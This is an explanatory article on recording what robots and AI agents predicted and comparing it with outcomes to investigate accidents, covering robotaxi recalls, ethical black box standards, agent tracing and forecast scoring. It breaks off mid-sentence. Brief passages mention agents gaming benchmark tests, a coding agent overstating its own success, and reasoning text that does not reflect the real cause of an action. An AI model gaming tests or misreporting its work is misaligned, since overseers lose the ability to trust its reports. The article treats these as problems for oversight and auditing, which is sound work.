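# Recording what AI systems predicted and comparing it with what happened

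## Why a record of predictions helps to explain an accident

Many AI systems make forecasts and use them to choose an action. A driverless car estimates where a nearby pedestrian will be in the next few seconds, and a software agent may state what it expects a command to do before running it. If the developer stores these forecasts and the time of each one, an investigator can later compare them with what happened and work out which part of the system went wrong. Air accident investigators have used onboard recordings since the 1950s, although an aircraft's data recorder holds no forecasts.

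### One collision, four explanations

In an invented case, a warehouse robot carrying bins predicts that an aisle will stay clear, drives in without slowing and hits a worker who has stepped out from between two shelves. The investigator learns from the robot's log of its position and speed that it held 1.5 metres per second until contact.

Any of four different faults would produce that same log. The detection software may have missed the worker. It may have detected her, but the forecasting software predicted that she would stay by the shelf. The forecast may have included the chance that she would step out, but the planning software gave too little weight to a possible injury compared with a late delivery. Or the planning software may have ordered the robot to slow down, but the order never reached the brakes. The first three faults require changes to different pieces of software, while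 the last requires a mechanic.

Now suppose the robot also stored its forecast just before it entered the aisle: "clear for the next four seconds, probability 97%". The planner and the brakes are then less likely to be at fault, because driving on was a reasonable response to that forecast and the robot did drive on. But the forecast alone doesn't show whether the robot missed the worker or misjudged them, since both faults lead to a forecast of a clear aisle. The entry needs to list the objects the forecast covers to distinguish these two faults, and the log also needs to include the plan to distinguish the remaining ones.

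| Fault | Objects detected | Forecast | Plan | Movement log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensed wrongly | No person | Aisle stays clear | Keep speed | 1.5 m/s |
| Predicted wrongly | Person by shelf | Person stays by shelf | Keep speed | 1.5 m/s |
| Weighed the harm wrongly | Person by shelf | 30% chance that person steps out | Keep speed | 1.5 m/s |
| Failed to carry out its plan | Person by shelf | 30% chance that person steps out | Slow to walking pace | 1.5 m/s |

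A forecast of 97% should fail about three times in a hundred, so one collision does not prove that the 97% was wrong, but it can show investigators where to look for an error.

The stored forecast is a *prediction record*, a written entry of what the system expected to happen, made before anyone knows the outcome. An *outcome record* is a later entry of what an instrument or a person observed. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with outside tools, the usual source is a *trace*, the time-ordered record of one run: inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" more broadly, for any record that the use of an AI system generates, including timestamps and error codes. *Reconstruction* means working out from such records what a system perceived, expected and did.

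*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the definition of an AI incident from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is a hazard. If the worker had jumped out of the way, the robot's run would have been a hazard instead of an incident, with the same prediction record and the same fault.

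### The same faults on public roads

Robotaxi companies have reported several of these faults to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in recall filings. On 8 April 2025 an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's driverless car company, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi predicted that the car would keep moving forward, so it slowed and steered right, but the car stopped. Zoox said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that at speeds over 40 mph its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of the other vehicle's behaviour, a fault that would have looked like a steering error to a bystander.

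Other filings concern sensing, including NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which covers Zoox software that may not detect heavy smoke near emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes the defect most similar to the warehouse case. A Zoox vehicle could lose track of a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, right beside it, though the company considered this highly unlikely while the vehicle was moving.

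Errors in weighing harm are harder to find labelled as such. In May 2024 a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), one of the conditions for such a collision is that the perception system "assigned a low damage score" to the pole. This score is an estimate of harm, but in Waymo's design the perception software produces it, so an investigator who looked for misjudged harm only in the planner would have missed the error. The four faults are failures at jobs that the system has to do, and different companies put those jobs in different modules.

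All of these diagnoses come from the companies themselves. Simulation allows a stricter check, because the experimenter can plant a fault and so knows the right answer. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) did this in *ACAV* with Apollo, Baidu's driving software. They collected 1,206 recordings of simulated accidents from versions of Apollo with planted faults, then ran an analysis tool on the messages exchanged between Apollo's modules, including predicted paths. The tool correctly identified the causal events in 96.44% of the accidents caused by prediction errors and 85.73% of those caused by planning errors. These results are for full recordings in a simulator, so they don't isolate how much the predicted paths contribute.

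One of their accidents illustrates that contribution. The simulated car overtook one vehicle at a junction, then decided to yield to another but hit it. The recorded predictions show that the software had at first failed to predict the second vehicle's path. By the time it predicted the path correctly, the car was travelling at 39 km/h with less than 14 metres to go, about 1.3 seconds at that speed, so the decision to yield was correct but too late. From the car's movements alone, the accident would look like late braking.

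*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports similar findings from track trials of Apollo. The researchers replayed the recorded data and found that the most common failure was in planning, with the car repeatedly switching between yielding to a pedestrian and overtaking. In another case the car had predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it, so moving forward seemed safe.

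### Where the four-way diagnosis breaks down

Accidents often have more than one cause. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides driving software into perception, prediction, planning and control, which are roughly the four jobs in the warehouse case. Its strict rule attributes a crash to one module only if that module made an error and every other module worked correctly throughout. The paper applied two existing test generators to a simulated car, and under this rule 47 of 98 failures from one generator and 190 of 265 from the other could not be attributed to a single module. A looser rule would assign more of them, but it would require some judgement about how to divide the blame.

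A wrong forecast in the log may also have done no harm. Wang and colleagues found that prediction errors of 0.1 metre led to a system failure in about 1% of cases, and errors of one metre in 45%. An investigator who finds a bad forecast shortly before a crash still has to show that a better forecast would have changed the plan.

Some accidents result from the way modules interact. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes a simulated car that drove toward a low sun. Its perception software correctly reported great uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planner made poor use of that uncertainty and accelerated into the other car. Neither module had failed badly on its own. A record that kept only the best guess of the position, without the uncertainty, would not have shown the cause.

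The diagnosis also works only if the system produces a separate forecast that can be stored. Wang and colleagues exclude driving systems in which a single neural network turns camera images into steering commands. The developer of such a system would have to add a forecast as an extra output.

The errors of agents built on language models are similarly hard to classify. Ezell and colleagues sort these errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, and stress that the categories describe observable flaws and do not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind. None of the categories is specifically for forecasting errors. If an agent deletes the wrong files because it expected a command to do something else, the error could be one of understanding or decision-making, and we could tell which only if the agent had stated what it expected.

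### Debugging, monitoring and investigation

People keep logs for different purposes, and a log that suits one purpose may be poor for another.

A developer who is debugging wants to return the system to the moment before the fault and step forward from there. *Checkpointing* software makes this possible by saving a snapshot of the agent's computational state at every step (*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, 2026). This can produce a lot of data. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes an agent that may make hundreds of calls to other programs when it processes a loan application. Most of the data can be deleted once the developer has fixed the fault.

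Monitoring performance requires less detail than explaining an accident does, but from far more runs. To learn how accurately a robot forecasts clear aisles, an analyst needs the forecast and the outcome for every aisle, including the thousands in which nothing happened. Which fields to record depends on what the analyst wants to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that, in benchmark tests, a record of the agent's steps may be enough to explore what it can do, but deciding whether it gamed the test also requires the full instructions and constraints.

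An incident investigator wants everything about one run, and nobody knows in advance which run that will be. The investigator may also be an outsider with no reason to trust whoever kept the log. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers and deployers to keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the code around it, along with the software version, change records and tool details. A snapshot meant for debugging might contain much of this, but in a form that only its developer can read. A monitoring table would have the forecast and the outcome, but would probably lack the objects and plan needed to tell the four faults apart.

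### The flight recorder and its limits as a model

The usual model for an investigator's log is the aircraft "black box". Large commercial aircraft in the United States carry two, according to *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigation agency. The voice recorder captures speech and other cockpit sounds. The data recorder stores 25 hours of data, covering at least 88 measured quantities on newly built aircraft, in a casing that can survive a crash and a fire.

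The federal rule, reproduced in omb.report's *FDR/CVR Data Reporting*, lists 91 quantities, including time, altitude, airspeed, the pilot's inputs to the controls and the positions of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. By comparing the inputs with the positions, an investigator can tell a wrong command from one that the aircraft failed to carry out. The list also includes targets, such as the selected altitude, and warnings, such as collision alerts, but not what the crew or the autopilot expected to happen next. The voice recorder captures some of these expectations because pilots discuss them with each other, but a warehouse robot has no such conversation to record.

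The rules for building, carrying and reading a flight recorder matter as much as what it records. Equipment makers build it to a published standard, and an airline may not operate the aircraft without it. After a serious accident, the airline must remove the recorder and preserve the data. The NTSB, which neither built the recorder nor flew the aircraft, then extracts and reads the data. With AI systems, the developer commonly holds the logs and does the analysis. Ezell and colleagues point out that this prevents outsiders from analysing the incident, and that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. A log that the developer holds and can edit is weak evidence, so designers of such logs use cryptographic fingerprints.

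Nobody can fly a crashed aircraft again, but an engineer can rerun software on the recorded inputs and get the same forecast, as long as the same version still exists. After two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, Waymo had replaced the software on its entire fleet by 12 January, according to its *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). Waymo could keep the old version for study, but someone who rents a language model from a provider may not be able to. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, calls running such an agent again "a new experiment, not a reproduction". The test software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore logs both the model name that the researcher requested and the name that the provider reported. Comparing the two may reveal a substitution, but it doesn't restore access to the old model. A prediction record is most useful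 in these cases because it is still available after the model is gone.

When a fleet runs one program, a wrong prediction in one vehicle's log is evidence about all the others, whereas two human drivers might make different mistakes. In the Phoenix collisions, two Waymo vehicles hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. The truck was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes, and Waymo concluded that its software had incorrectly predicted the truck's motion.

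### Origins of the proposal

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed the equivalent of a flight data recorder for robots. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*.

Between those two papers, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) extended the proposal from robots to AI in general. It recommended that standards bodies work with universities and industry on audit trail requirements for safety-critical AI. It defined an audit trail as a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and potentially in its design and testing, so the record could begin with the decision to build the system. The paper cited flight data recorders as a precedent, and noted that AI then had no established equivalent of IEC 61508, a safety standard that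 the nuclear industry and others require.

A year later an international group called for a black box in every autonomous system, including robot lawnmowers. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) reports that the group expected pressure from insurers, courts and customers, and did not ask for government mandates.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes auditability a principle for AI agents, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. It recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. The list does not include the outcome the agent expected, although the reasoning traces may happen to contain it.

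## What to record, and when to write it down

A robot or software agent works in a repeating cycle. It senses its surroundings, predicts what will happen, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result. An investigator needs an entry from each step. If the warehouse robot detected the worker but wrongly predicted that she would stay by the shelf, its entries might look like this:

| Step | What to store | Example |
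|---|---|---|
| Sense | Time, input, objects detected | 14:02:07.3; camera frame 88121; person by shelf, 4 m ahead |
| Predict | Software version and settings, expected state, probability, time horizon | Forecaster 4.2; person stays by shelf; 97%; next 4 s |
| Choose | Options considered and the expected result of each | Keep speed: on time. Slow down: 9 s late |
| Act | Command and time sent | Hold 1.5 m/s; 14:02:07.4 |
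| Observe | What happened, when, and the source | Contact; 14:02:10.0; bump sensor |

An investigator needs the version and settings to rerun the same software. A language model's settings include its *temperature*, which controls how random its choice of words is. For a large input such as a camera image, the entry can point to a copy stored elsewhere.

A prediction without a time horizon can't be checked. If a robot predicts "the aisle will stay clear" without saying for how long, someone stepping out an hour later makes the prediction false, even though the robot has already left. A prediction also needs a probability or some other measure of uncertainty, because a planner should respond differently to a 97% forecast and a 60% one.

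The rejected options show whether the planner evaluated slowing down. If it did, the investigator can ask how it weighted nine seconds of delay against a 3% chance that the worker would move. If the planner chooses partly at random, the entry should also give the probability that it would choose the action it did, because some later analyses need it.

Each outcome record needs to name its source, because the instrument that measured the outcome may share the fault under investigation. Suppose the robot's camera software never detected the worker, and the robot brushed against her. An outcome record from the same software would show a clear aisle and a correct prediction, while a bump sensor or the worker herself would contradict it. Each outcome record also needs the identifier of its prediction, because a robot that makes ten four-second forecasts every second has about forty awaiting outcomes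 at any moment.

### Storing the prediction before the outcome

A forecast written down after an accident is weak evidence. A developer who knows that the worker stepped out may, in good faith, remember the robot's forecast as less certain than it was. A language model has a similar problem if we ask it afterwards what it had expected, because the outcome is now part of its input.

Forecasts can shift even before the outcome is known. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to estimate the chance that a coding agent would complete a task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. An agent that saw only the task and the existing code gave 45%, and said the main risk was that the coder might not know the exact name of an outside setting. An agent that saw the finished code gave 82%, but the code failed. Neither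 agent had seen the test result, so plausible-looking work was apparently enough to raise the estimate. Over 100 tasks, forecasts made without seeing the finished code separated successes from failures slightly better for all three models tested, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

It is safest for a robot to save its prediction before sending the command. Otherwise, a collision that cuts the power could destroy the entry the investigator most wants. But if the robot always waits for its log, a slow disk could make it brake late. A sensible exception would be to send emergency commands at once and log them immediately afterwards.

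Time stamps alone may not establish the order of entries. The draft standard for robots by Winfield and colleagues calls for recording the time on both the robot's clock and the recorder's, in case the two differ. In its sample log, a user's command to resume has the same time stamp as an earlier command to halt, although the entries on either side of it are more than ten seconds later. This is presumably a mistake in preparing the example, but real logs contain mistakes too, and numbering the entries in sequence would preserve their order.

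### The ethical black box

Winfield, Jirotka and their collaborators have done the most sustained work on a recorder for robots, which they call an *ethical black box*. The 2017 proposal was to continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) discusses robots with an "ethical governor", software that checks proposed actions against ethical rules. It describes the governor's internal state as crucial for accident investigators, but does not settle which data to record, how often or over what period.

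An early version of the recorder was for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled research robot. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield listed its fields: the robot's type and serial number, two motor values, eight infrared readings, the battery level and a code for the current decision, such as "turn left". He suggested an optional field for the reason, such as "avoid obstacle right". Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't interfere with the robot. This means the robot can't wait for the recorder to confirm that it has saved a prediction. The robot can still send the prediction before moving, but there is no guarantee that it arrives before the robot moves.

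The project also built a recorder for another robot, MIRO, before publishing the draft standard in 2022. The draft has one record that describes the robot and names a responsible person, one that summarises the contents of the log, and many "robot data" records, which can contain these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| botT | Time on the robot's own clock |
| actD, actV | Position demanded of a motor or joint, and its actual position |
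| tchS, irSe, lfSe, gyrV, accV, tmpV | Readings for touch, infrared, line following, rotation, acceleration and temperature |
| micI, camF | Sound clip, camera frame |
| txtC, txtR | User's command, robot's reply |
| decC | Decision code, with an optional reason |
| batL, wifi | Battery level, network connection |
| sysX | Anything the manufacturer chooses to define |
| chkS | Checksum, for detecting a corrupted record |

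None of these fields holds a predicted outcome. The demanded position comes closest, and comparing it with the actual position would identify the fault in which the brakes never received the order to slow down. In the draft's example of the decision field, the robot turns left and the reason is "obstacle detected". That reason describes what the robot sensed but omits what it predicted would happen if it drove on.

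A manufacturer could put forecasts in the sysX field, which allows up to 99 custom entries. But two manufacturers would probably format them differently, and an investigator would need a separate guide to each. A dedicated field for the expected state, probability and horizon would be a small addition. Of the fields in the table for a robot data record, the draft also makes only the robot's time and the checksum mandatory, so a record with no sensor readings or decisions would still comply.

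In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield called the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and their format, and he invited comments. The group has since tried the recorder in staged accidents. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteer investigators combined the recorder's data with interviews with the wearer and witnesses.

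### What AI agents should log, and what they log by default

For agents built on language models, Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what the developer or deployer should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report may circulate widely, so it leaves out sensitive material. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, shows what a developer's tools are likely to capture. It organises data into *spans*, each a timed record of one operation, such as a call to a model. The fields come from OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, and the rules on when to record them come from its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

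| Item | Incident report (Ezell and colleagues) | Kept for investigators (Ezell and colleagues) | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete, for the model and the code around it | Off by default |
| Model version and settings | Exact version, non-sensitive settings | Change log for each version | Model names, temperature and seed, where available |
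| Tool calls | Tool's name, version and abilities | Actions attempted, data returned, errors | Tool's name; arguments and results off by default |
| State of the tool | No item | Before, during and after use | No field |
| Expected result | No item | No item | No field |

Recording the tool's state is especially useful for tracking outcomes. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a shopping cart, whose contents before and after a purchase show what the agent did, regardless of what it told the user.

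Their closest items to a prediction are the model's reasoning text and its planned actions. They also ask developers to keep a description of what the agent was "likely trying to achieve" with each call to an outside program. Someone has to infer that description, and if they do it after an incident, it has the same weakness as any forecast written in hindsight. An appendix to the paper lists "incorrect expectation of information" among an agent's possible errors, although the paper doesn't ask anyone to record the expectation.

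OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. The default trace of a file deletion would therefore show when the agent called a deletion tool, but not which files it asked to delete or what the tool returned. The standard has fields for evaluation scores, but these are for grading a response after it is produced.

Developers can add a custom attribute for the expected result. Tracing software usually sends a span to storage when the operation ends, so a prediction attached to the span would arrive together with the result. To avoid this, developers can put the attribute in a separate log entry and send it before the call.

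The standard is still changing. According to Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry, the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. A more general standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is in its final production steps. ISO says it provides requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) connects it with Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which covers record-keeping.

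### Obtaining a prediction from a language model

A planner that compares possible futures has to compute them first, so the developer only has to copy an existing value to log the planner's prediction. A language-model agent usually has no such value to copy.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop used by a popular family of open-source agents. The software gives the model a list of messages, starting with its instructions and the user's request, and the model returns text. If the text contains a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the list and gives the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the number of steps reaches a limit. The loop never requires the model to state what it expects a tool to return.

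A language model predicts the next piece of text, so a high probability for the next word of a deletion command doesn't mean the command is likely to delete the right files.

The developer can instruct the agent to write a forecast. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, give a number from 0 to 100 at every step for the chance that it would eventually complete its task. The tasks came from two text-based simulated environments and a simulated online shop. In one test on the shop, the untrained model wrote the number in the required format in only 8% of samples. Hathidara's software replaced missing numbers with a neutral 50%. This is convenient for training, but in an accident log it would look like a real forecast, so the log should mark the forecast as missing.

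The untrained model's forecasts were also close to guesswork. In pairs of steps, one from a successful run and one from a failed run, the forecast was higher for the successful run 46% to 58% of the time, depending on the environment. Guessing would give 50%. Hathidara then trained the model with a reward for forecasts that matched the eventual outcome, and the figure rose to between 68% and 85%. These scores partly reflect how far along the run was. After an adjustment for step number and output length, the trained model still scored 63% to 81%, while the untrained model stayed near 50%.

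Larger models write forecasts more readily, but tend to be too optimistic. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for their chance of success on command-line tasks before they acted. On one set of tasks, the average forecast exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. In an extreme case, Kaddour and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since superseded, forecast an average 99% chance of success before starting work but completed only 22% of the tasks. An investigator can learn almost nothing from a log in which nearly every forecast is 99%.

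All three experiments collected forecasts of success on the whole task. To explain why an agent deleted the wrong files, we would want a forecast for the single command, such as "removes 12 files, all in the temporary folder". The software could check that forecast seconds later by listing the deleted files.

**Reading internal activations.** A neural network computes intermediate numbers, called *activations*, while producing its output. An engineer can save the activations from past runs, label each run with its outcome and fit a small classifier, or *probe*, that estimates the outcome from the activations. In later runs, the probe can produce a probability just before each action, even if the model writes nothing about what it expects. The engineer needs access to the model's internals, which customers who rent the model usually lack, and has to recheck the probe whenever the developer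 updates the model.

Hathidara's test of a simpler internal signal shows how that check can fail after a model is trained. A model's output has high *entropy* when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Before training, low entropy predicted success better than the model's stated confidence in all three environments. After training, the signal scored 40% and 43% in two of them, worse than guessing, because the model had become most certain of its word choices on steps from runs that failed.

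**Using a separate predictor.** A second program can make the forecast while the acting agent works undisturbed. In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, the forecasting agents used the same underlying model as the coding agent, and the one that forecast before the work began could read the code but not change or run it. This approach works with almost any agent, but it records only what the predictor expected. If the predictor gives 45% and the agent goes ahead, we still don't know what the agent expected.

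A good score doesn't solve this problem. Hathidara also built a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output. It outscored the trained model's own confidence in two of the three environments, although it had no information about what the agent was trying to do. Such a predictor might be a useful alarm, but an investigator couldn't learn from its forecasts why the agent chose an action.

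### Whether the forecast drove the action

A conventional planner uses its forecast to choose an action, so an engineer can change the forecast, run the planner again and see whether it chooses a different action. A language model's stated forecast is part of the text it generates, and the model may not have used that forecast to choose its action.

The order in which a model writes its action and its confidence matters. Hathidara's prompt asks for the action on the first line and the confidence on the second. The model writes from beginning to end, so the confidence can't have influenced the action above it, although it may influence later actions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence exceeded the observed success rate under all three prompting methods it tested. It attributes this to agents' tendency to justify an action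 they have already committed to instead of criticising it. If that's right, a forecast written after the action is partly an attempt to justify it.

A developer can ask the agent for its forecast first, ideally with a separate forecast for each option, such as deleting the folder or moving it to an archive. This would also fill the field for rejected options. It requires more text at every step and may change the agent's behavior, since an agent that has to describe how a deletion could go wrong may delete less often. That isn't a problem if the question is a permanent part of the agent, but an investigator who adds it only for a rerun is examining a slightly different system.

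Putting the forecast first still doesn't prove that the agent used it. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning is not always faithful to the process that produced its action. One test is to change the forecast in the text from 95% to 20% and let the model continue many times from each version. If it deletes the folder as often after 20% as after 95%, the stated number had little effect on the choice. The test requires the original model, so the developer should run it before deployment rather than after an accident.

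The prediction record also needs a field for how the forecast was obtained. An investigator should give more weight to a value that a planner used than to a sentence that a language model wrote after acting, but can't tell them apart if the log records both only as "97%".

### How much to store

The draft standard suggests recording motor and short-range sensor values every two seconds. For the warehouse robot, an eight-hour shift would produce 14,400 records, which take about 3 megabytes of storage at roughly 200 bytes each. A camera frame every ten seconds, at the 307,200 bytes in the draft's example, adds 885 megabytes, or twice that if the recorder writes the image as hexadecimal text, as the draft specifies.

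The size of a forecast depends on how much detail the robot predicts. If it tracks 20 objects, with three possible paths for each and eight points along every path, one forecast contains 480 points. Each point needs five four-byte numbers, two for position and three for uncertainty, so the forecast takes 9,600 bytes, or about 10 kilobytes with the time, version and plan. At ten forecasts a second, the shift produces 2.9 gigabytes, about three times as much as the camera frames. One forecast every two seconds would need only 144 megabytes, but at 1.5 metres per second the robot travels three metres between entries, and the decisive forecast could easily go unrecorded.

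A language-model agent's forecasts take up little space. Three hundred tool calls with a 200-byte forecast each come to 60 kilobytes. The prompts can take up much more, because the software sends the model the whole list of messages again at every step. If each step adds 2 kilobytes, saving the complete input every time takes about 90 megabytes, while saving each message once takes 600 kilobytes. Saving each message once preserves the same information as long as the log also records whenever the software shortens or rewrites the list.

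Developers can reduce these amounts by *sampling*, or keeping a random share of runs. A 1% sample can be enough to estimate how often forecasts are right, but it would miss 99 out of every 100 collisions. Choosing runs less randomly doesn't help much if the software has to choose at the start. Under the OpenTelemetry standard, the details that should be available at that point include the type of operation, the provider and the model, which can't be used to predict whether a particular run will end in an incident. However, the standard allows a separate routine to save the full content of every call, whether or not the call is in the sample.

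*Event-triggered recording* keeps everything for a short time and saves it permanently only when something happens. Flight recorders and the ethical black box both overwrite their oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that a car's recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds. If the warehouse robot saves its forecasts from 30 seconds before each hard stop or contact to 10 seconds after it, each event takes 4 megabytes, and twenty events in a shift take 80 megabytes.

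A log that contains only these events can't be used to measure accuracy, because nearly every saved forecast of a clear aisle would be one that failed. Saving a 30-byte summary of every forecast, with its time, probability and identifier, takes only about 9 megabytes a shift and lets an analyst count the successes too. A small random sample of full recordings would show what ordinary runs look like.

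The recording is also lost if the trigger doesn't detect the event, as when a robot brushes past a worker without registering contact. Stored predictions offer an additional trigger, since the software can save the recording whenever an observation differs sharply from the forecast. This would catch near misses that no bump sensor would register, such as a worker who steps out and jumps clear in time. It would still miss a worker the robot never detected, so people in the warehouse also need a way to trigger a recording themselves, such as a button on the robot. The robot then has to store enough minutes of recording for someone to reach the button.

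## Matching predictions with outcomes and measuring the gap

An investigator must pair the warehouse robot's prediction records with its outcome records before comparing them. A pairing mistake can make a forecaster look better or worse than it is, and the mistake may not be visible in the scores.

### Joining the records

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that matches records by a shared key, for services such as the MSN news site. When the software picks a story for a reader, it logs a key, the reader's details, the story and the probability with which it chose that story. If the reader clicks, the click arrives separately with the same key, and another program joins the two records.

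Agarwal and colleagues had seen logs go wrong in several ways. A log may contain only a pointer to the reader's details, which another program may update before anyone analyses the log. MSN's editors sometimes overrule the software by locking a breaking story in place. A typical system then logs the editors' story with a probability that belongs to a different story. To avoid this mismatch, the log should include both the action the software chose and the action that took place.

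Late outcomes cause a different error. Readers click quickly on sensational headlines, so a system that counts clicks as they arrive will temporarily overrate those stories. The Microsoft system therefore waits the same amount of time after every decision, ten minutes for MSN, before it releases the joined record. The warehouse robot's wrong forecasts can be identified sooner than its correct ones. A collision can disprove "clear for the next four seconds" after one second, but the forecast can't be confirmed until all four have passed. An analyst who stops counting after two seconds will have some of the failures and none of the successes, so she should count only forecasts whose full period has passed.

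Some outcomes take weeks or years to observe. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring a substitute that is available sooner, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This gives an earlier warning, although a model could still predict the first five days well while its longer forecasts got worse.

### Missing and self-reported outcomes

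If no click arrives in time, the Microsoft system can record a zero. That is reasonable for a news site, where not clicking is an outcome. In an accident log, a missing report doesn't mean that no harm occurred.

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 deliveries and the company learns the condition of 900 parcels, 18 of them damaged. Leaving out the other 100 gives a damage rate of 2%. The true rate could be from 1.8%, if all 100 arrived intact, to 11.8%, if none did. The missing cases are also unlikely to be typical, since a robot that loses power in a crash can't upload its report. The company could narrow the range by phoning a random sample of the customers for those 100 deliveries.

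An AI agent may also report the outcomes used to check its own forecasts. A coding agent might forecast a 90% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and then report that it completed 90. Its reported success rate would match its forecasts, but if independent tests show that only 60 of the programs work, the forecasts were 30 percentage points too high. A single misunderstanding of the request can cause both the wrong forecast and the wrong report.

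Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, use a log format that keeps such sources apart. Their software controls the training of a language model. At each interval it picks a bundle of settings, such as how many answers the model generates for each problem. The log stores the action and its outcome in separate fields, and the fields fill up in this order:

| Stage | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Before the action | Event identifier, fingerprint of the data the controller could see |
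| Decision | Option chosen, probability of choosing each option |
| After the action | Cost, progress, whether the software undid the step, fingerprint of the next state |
| After the trace is frozen | Reference scores for every option |

A separate program calculates the reference scores. The software joins them to the trace only after it has recorded a fingerprint of the whole trace, so the controller can't have used the scores to make its decisions. The program can score the rejected options because this part of the study runs in a simulation with known equations. Even in the simulation, the scores apply only to the situations that occurred, and a different early choice would have led to different situations later.

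The list of fields doesn't include the controller's own estimate of risk, which is the prediction we need. An investigator would have to rerun the saved controller to recover it.

### When an agent learns from mismatched records

Some agents read records of their earlier actions before choosing a new one, so matching an action with the wrong outcome can cause the next mistake as well as hide the last one. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReplayLens* with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They showed the model 24 scored records of earlier choices among four ways of selecting data to train a classifier, then had it choose again. In one version, they swapped the scores between actions. In another, they moved each action and its score together to a different place in the list.

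Swapping the scores between actions changed about 81% of the decisions, after correcting for random variation between repeated calls. Moving each action together with its score changed none. The model's decisions depended on the score attached to each action, as we would want, but this also made it very vulnerable to a log that attached scores to the wrong actions.

In a longer task, new experiments didn't undo the harm done by swapped scores. The agent started with eight past results and ran three experiments of its own before submitting a final choice. Its submissions averaged 0.618 on the final test (higher is better) with correct records and 0.359 with swapped scores. A simple random search that started from the same swapped scores reached 0.443. In a debugging task, swapped scores changed 60% of the agent's first choices but only 17% of its final ones, perhaps because it could test each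 patch as it went.

The order of records can matter when memory is limited. Xu and colleagues built a memory with 16 slots that discarded the oldest entry when a new one arrived. Loading the same events in a different order left different entries in memory and changed 57% of decisions. A team that restores an agent's memory from a backup could therefore change its behaviour by loading the records in a different order, even if the records themselves are unchanged. The tests used short menus of options and histories designed to tell different rules apart, so that percentage may not carry over to ordinary work.

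### Measuring the error

For a predicted position, the natural measure is distance. If the robot predicts that a worker will be at (2.0, 1.0) metres and she turns out to be at (2.3, 1.4), the error is

√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres.

Whether that is a bad forecast depends on the uncertainty the robot stated. If it stated a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each direction, an error of this size is ordinary. If it stated 0.1 metres, she is three standard deviations from the predicted position in one direction and four in the other, and the robot was far too confident. Errors usually grow as the robot predicts further ahead, so an analyst shouldn't average the errors of one-second and four-second forecasts.

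For an event that either happens or doesn't, let p be the forecast probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference over N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The *logarithmic score* uses the probability that the forecast gave to whatever actually happened:

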